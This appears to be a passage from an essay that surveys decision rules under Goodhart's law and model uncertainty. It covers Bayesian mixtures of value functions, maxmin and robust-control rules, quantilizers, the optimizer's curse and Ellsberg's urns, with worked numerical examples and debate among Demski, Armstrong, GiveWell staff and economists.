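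An agent whose prior excludes the truth can become confident in a false hypothesis. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of the 60% hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about ten, which puts the odds at about 58 to 1 in favor of one of the false hypotheses. Later tosses can make the agent just as confident in the other one.

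Demski would also want the agent's estimates to be calibrated, so that no systematic correction up or down would improve them. Suppose options that an agent estimates above 0.99 keep turning out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner would notice and lower those estimates, and its new top choices might have estimates of about 0.989. A Bayesian agent might never make this correction if all its hypotheses treat the estimates as unbiased, however often the bias recurs.

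Demski told a commenter that a correction can matter even if it preserves the ranking. It leaves the final choice unchanged but can affect an earlier one, such as whether to pay to keep access to a group of options that the agent tends to overrate.

An agent can calibrate its estimates only where it has a track record, and hard optimization tends to lead to options unlike any it has tried. Its own model can't make up for the missing record, as the false gains in Bastani and colleagues' refugee simulation showed.

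### Values that get outvoted

Developers who are unsure what people value could give an AI system several candidate value functions and have it maximize their probability-weighted average. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong defended this approach. Demski objects that if each candidate is slightly wrong, and therefore unsafe to optimize hard, their average is also slightly wrong. The average may withstand more optimization before it fails, but it could then fail just as badly.

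He also argues that the true value function is guaranteed to influence the AI's choice only if it has more than half the weight. Suppose every candidate scores outcomes from 0 to 1 and the true one has a weight of 40%. A plan that scores 0 on the true function and 1 on all the others averages 0.6. It beats both a compromise that scores 0.55 on every function and a plan that scores 1 on the true function and 0 on the rest, which averages 0.4. If the true function had a weight of 60%, a plan that scored 1 on it would average at least 0.6. The other functions could contribute at most 0.4 to any plan's average, so the AI would have to choose a plan that scores at least a third on the true function.

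Armstrong replied in the comments that this assumes value is roughly linear in resources. Suppose the AI divides its resources between the true value, with a weight of 40%, and a rival with a weight of 60%. If each value is proportional to its share, the AI gets the best weighted average by giving everything to the rival. But if each value is the logarithm of its share, a share of zero is infinitely bad, and the best split gives the true value 40%. Armstrong thinks human values do have steep losses when something essential disappears, and that an AI that knew this would protect them.

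Demski was reluctant to rely on an assumption about resources. He mentioned another rule, which raises each candidate's score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. With proportional values, this also gives the true value 40% of the resources, because the logarithm of the product is the weighted average of the logarithms of the scores. Armstrong uses the same formula to describe what people want, while for Demski it is a different way of choosing when nobody is sure what they want.

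In practice the candidates would overlap, since the AI would have learned them all from the same human feedback. Demski expects them to agree about familiar plans and disagree about strange ones, where an AI searching for very high scores is also likely to look. A commenter suggested that the AI would ask people for guidance whenever plausible candidates disagreed. Demski answered that at some point further questions would no longer be worth asking, and the AI would then optimize whatever mixture remained. He concluded that the case for maximizing expected value is unclear, not that it is wrong to do so.

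### What a minimum can cost

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong argues that anyone who uses a pessimistic rule, such as maximizing the minimum over all the candidates, should have a reason to think it will work. That reason is information about what can go wrong and how badly, so it belongs in the Bayesian mixture, where the AI can weigh those risks against other gains.

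To compare the two approaches, he considers an AI that knows which features of the world might matter but not which ones do. Some are ordinary goods that it can trade off against each other. Others, perhaps including the existence of conscious minds, might be necessary for anything to have value. If there are 100 possibly necessary features and exactly one really is necessary, losing any one of them reduces the total value in the Bayesian mixture by 1%. An AI that maximizes the minimum behaves as if losing any of them would destroy all value.

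This can make the pessimistic AI reckless with ordinary goods. Suppose one of the 100 features is already gone, and the AI can choose between two plans:

| Plan | Ordinary goods | Chance of restoring the feature | Minimum score | Bayesian score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 990,000 |
| Try to restore it | 1 | 1 in a billion | 0.000000001 | 0.99 |

The minimum rule selects the second plan and would do so however large the number in the first row was, so there is no limit to how much value it can sacrifice for a tiny gain.

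Armstrong admits that he set up the comparison in the mixture's favor, because he built the mixture with care and then only took a minimum over its parts. A better minimum would account for the tradeoffs, but would then look much like the mixture. He also allows that people may be so bad at writing down their uncertainty that a crude minimum would be safer in practice, though he thinks this is unlikely.

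His argument doesn't apply to features that the AI's model leaves out. If the AI's goal includes only world GDP and human survival, no weighting of the two will make it account for whether people are happy. The argument also fails if the AI puts a feature in the wrong group, such as by treating something necessary as an ordinary good. Misjudging how many features matter does much less damage.

### An opponent who chooses the worst case

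A commenter on Armstrong's post gave an example in which it is right to plan for the worst case. A driver has to cross an area where an opponent has laid landmines, some of which are duds. The driver can't predict where the mines are, but knows the opponent placed them to do as much harm as possible.

Suppose a driver must choose between two routes, one of which is mined. If the driver takes the mined route, the mine goes off 80% of the time on the left and 40% of the time on the right. A driver who thinks the mine is equally likely to be on either route will always go right and expect a 20% risk. An opponent who anticipates this will mine the right route, and the real risk will be 40%. If the driver instead goes left at random one time in three, the risk is about 27% wherever the mine is.

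The driver could try to get the same result from a prior. The opponent's best strategy is to mine the left route one time in three, and if the driver believes this, both routes carry a 27% risk. But the driver has to work out the worst case first to find this prior. The prior also gives the driver no reason to randomize, because it makes the two routes look equally good. If the driver always took the same route, though, the opponent would soon mine it.

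Demski similarly thinks that adversarial Goodhart calls for randomization, and he mentions quantilizers as an example. He likes that quantilizers permit more optimization when estimates are more trustworthy. He adds that the adversary doesn't have to be real, and the one behind a KL penalty, for example, is imaginary.

### Where the prior comes from

A decision-maker who doubts their prior can put a prior over possible priors. In the example with options A and B, suppose they can't tell whether the true values have a standard deviation of 1 or 3, and give each a 50% chance. The three estimates are about five times as likely if the standard deviation is 1, which raises the probability of 1 to 84%. The posterior means are then 0.84 for A and 0.83 for B, so A wins. If the decision-maker had started with a 60% chance that the standard deviation is 1, the means would be 0.77 and 0.82, and B would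 win. The choice therefore depends on the starting probabilities, which are also a guess.

*AISC team report* describes this as a regress. An agent doesn't have the ideal beliefs that the Bayesian argument requires, only an estimate of them. That estimate is a proxy, so maximizing value under it is again subject to Goodhart's law. Modeling the error in the estimate adds another level to the regress. The team hopes that the first round of Bayesian reasoning leaves a smaller gap, but it doubts that further rounds help, because the first estimate should already include everything the agent knows. If a second round improves on it, the agent did the first one badly.

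In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), Christian Smith, who led work on the main cost-effectiveness models at the charity evaluator GiveWell, accepts Smith and Winkler's correction for organizations with plenty of data on past estimates and their outcomes. But few charitable programs have had their effects measured rigorously, and some causes are so new that no such data could exist. He uses the term "wrong-way reduction" for replacing a hard problem with a simple method that needs something nobody has.

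To illustrate, he tries to estimate the chance that someone will create a working computer emulation of a human brain in his lifetime. He starts with 1 in 10,000, switches to 1 in 100 and settles on 1 in 1,000. If a project's value is proportional to that chance, his first two estimates give values that differ by a factor of 100. He argues that treating every possibility as equally likely doesn't help, because ignorance is not a probability distribution. For example, if researchers have tested a vitamin at one dose, a charity that wants to give people three times that dose should ask experts about it instead of assuming a 50% chance that it works better than expected.

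He recommends testing models where results come quickly and favoring options that look good under several different models, but he offers no formula to replace the prior. He gives the example of mosquito nets, which trials, national malaria trends and mosquito biology all support.

In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the essay, one commenter replied that people can always specify a prior, and that Bayesians already treat shaky probabilities differently by revising them more readily. The commenter added that counting the models that favor an option is also subject to the optimizer's curse, because the option with the highest count will tend to have been lucky in its models. Another participant posted a response from GiveWell, whose staff had looked for a way to adjust for the curse and found nothing promising. They had instead commissioned an independent review of their most disputed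 recommendation, treating children for parasitic worms, and funded research that might prove it wrong.

These replies show that it is always possible to form a prior, which Christian Smith hadn't denied. He doubts that made-up priors improve decisions. Judging whether they do requires a track record, and such priors have hardly any in the areas that worry him most.

### A discount that grows with the search

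Roger Dearnaley's *Approximately Bayesian Reasoning* gives a different reason for using pessimism as well as a prior. Real agents lack the computing power to apply Bayes' rule exactly, so the values they calculate contain errors, and picking the option with the highest value brings back the optimizer's curse. Particle physicists correct for the same problem, which they call the look-elsewhere effect, when they search for a signal in many places.

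Dearnaley proposes subtracting about two standard deviations of the calculation error from each option's value when there are 40 options, and about five when there are 200,000. The second figure is somewhat high. If all the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the largest error averages 2.2 standard deviations among 40 options and 4.5 among 200,000.

The discount should depend on how many options are close enough to win. Dearnaley suggests drawing error bars around all 200,000 options, counting those that overlap with the top one, and recalculating the discount for that smaller number, repeating until the result stops changing. Options that share errors count for less. An agent facing a single bet needs no such correction because it isn't searching through many options.

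This is consistent with the result that a posterior mean needs no extra discount for winning, if we treat the calculated value as one more noisy estimate. Shrinkage deducts more from higher estimates, and the top estimate is higher when there are more options, so the winner's discount grows with the number of options without any extra correction. When the options are all equally good, this discount matches the averages above. If true values vary as much as the errors, the right average discount falls to 1.5 standard deviations for 40 options and 3.2 for 200,000, so Dearnaley's figures are too pessimistic. His rule is useful when an agent knows the size of its calculation errors but has no good estimate of how much the options really differ.

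### Caution without a single prior

Economists have developed theories in which a cautious person doesn't rely on just one prior. *Maxmin expected utility with a non-unique prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A contains 50 black and 50 red balls, and urn B contains 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colors. A person wins $100 by correctly guessing the color of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people don't care which color they bet on, but prefer to bet on urn A.

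No single prior can explain this. Someone who prefers urn A when betting on black must think black has a probability below one half in urn B, and preferring urn A for red implies the same about red, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people know too little about urn B to form one prior, so people consider a set of priors and value each bet by its lowest expected utility across the set. If the set runs from 40% black to 60% black, either bet on urn B is worth $40, compared with $50 for urn A.

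They prove that a person chooses this way exactly when their preferences satisfy a short list of axioms. One of these, uncertainty aversion, requires that if two bets are equally attractive, hedging by mixing them at random is at least as good as taking either one. For example, tossing a fair coin to choose which color to bet on in urn B gives a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. Another axiom requires that mixing each of two bets with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them.

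The theory leaves open which priors belong in the set. In robust control, an approach that Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought from engineering into economics, the decision-maker starts from one model that they regard as a good approximation. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2002), in *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion*, imagine a malevolent nature that replaces this model with a worse one, q. The decision-maker picks the action that maximizes

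lowest value over all q of: average utility under q + θ × KL(q, model)

The KL term keeps the worst-case model close to the original, and a smaller θ means more caution. If an action's utility is normal with mean μ and variance σ², its value is μ − σ²/(2θ), the same formula as the pessimistic reward for an ensemble of reward models. An investment with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 therefore ranks below one with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1 whenever θ is below 3.75.

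In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, Hansen and Sargent (2010) suggest choosing θ by asking how easily one could use data to distinguish the feared model from the original. Suppose there are 100 observations with a standard deviation of 1. A test between the original model and one whose mean is 0.2 lower would give the wrong answer 16% of the time, so the fear is reasonable. If the mean were 0.6 lower, the test would be wrong only about 0.1% of the time, so one would almost certainly have noticed the problem in the data. This method works for small errors throughout the data but not for rare disasters, which would probably not appear in 100 observations.

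*Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2023) separates two kinds of doubt. Someone may trust a family of models but not know how likely each one is, or may distrust the models themselves. Averaging over the models with a better prior can help with the first kind, but it can't make up for every model in the family being wrong, which is the problem Demski raises about realizability.

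Hansen and colleagues also show that a robust choice can be interpreted as a Bayesian one. If it makes no difference whether nature or the decision-maker moves first, the robust choice is also optimal for someone who believes the worst-case model. This supports Armstrong's claim that a prior can express caution, but here the prior is derived from the caution and doesn't justify it.

Such priors can be peculiar. In *Knightian uncertainty*, Nate Soares describes Bayesian agents who avoid ambiguous bets, among them "Paranoid Perry", who assumes that ambiguity will work against him. To avoid Ellsberg's urn B, Perry would have to believe that it is short of black balls when he bets on black and short of red balls when he bets on red. Soares takes this as a reason to reject the maxmin rule. Someone who endorses Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms could equally take it as a reason not to represent the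 preference with a single prior.

### Disputes about facts and about standards

Several of these disagreements are about facts. An agent's track record shows whether its estimates are calibrated. Whether an AI would sacrifice a true value depends on how steeply that value falls when something is missing and how much the candidates agree about unusual plans. The landmine driver should plan for the worst case if someone is trying to hit the vehicle. An experiment could test whether people make fewer dangerous mistakes when they write down a mixture or when they write down a minimum.

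Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same information. Two people can know the same things about Ellsberg's urns, yet one will pay $5 to bet on urn A and the other won't. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternative under every prior in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility is at least as high. If urn B may hold anywhere from 40 to 60 black balls, neither urn is better under every prior. The preference for urn A then depends on comparing the urns by their lowest expected utility, while someone who wants the highest expected utility under a single prior uses a different standard.

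Armstrong's argument is convincing when a person is cautious because they believe something will go wrong, since they can say how likely and how bad it is. It is weaker against someone who doesn't trust any number they could give. Armstrong judges the minimum by its average result under a mixture, and this person denies having a mixture they could use to judge anything.

Giving up the single prior still leaves some guessing, because somebody has to choose the set of priors or the value of θ. A set that is too wide can lead to the huge sacrifices in Armstrong's example, while one that is too narrow may leave out the truth. People who plan for the worst case also have to decide what to measure in it, and in Xiao and colleagues' analysis that choice determined whether pessimism came out ahead.
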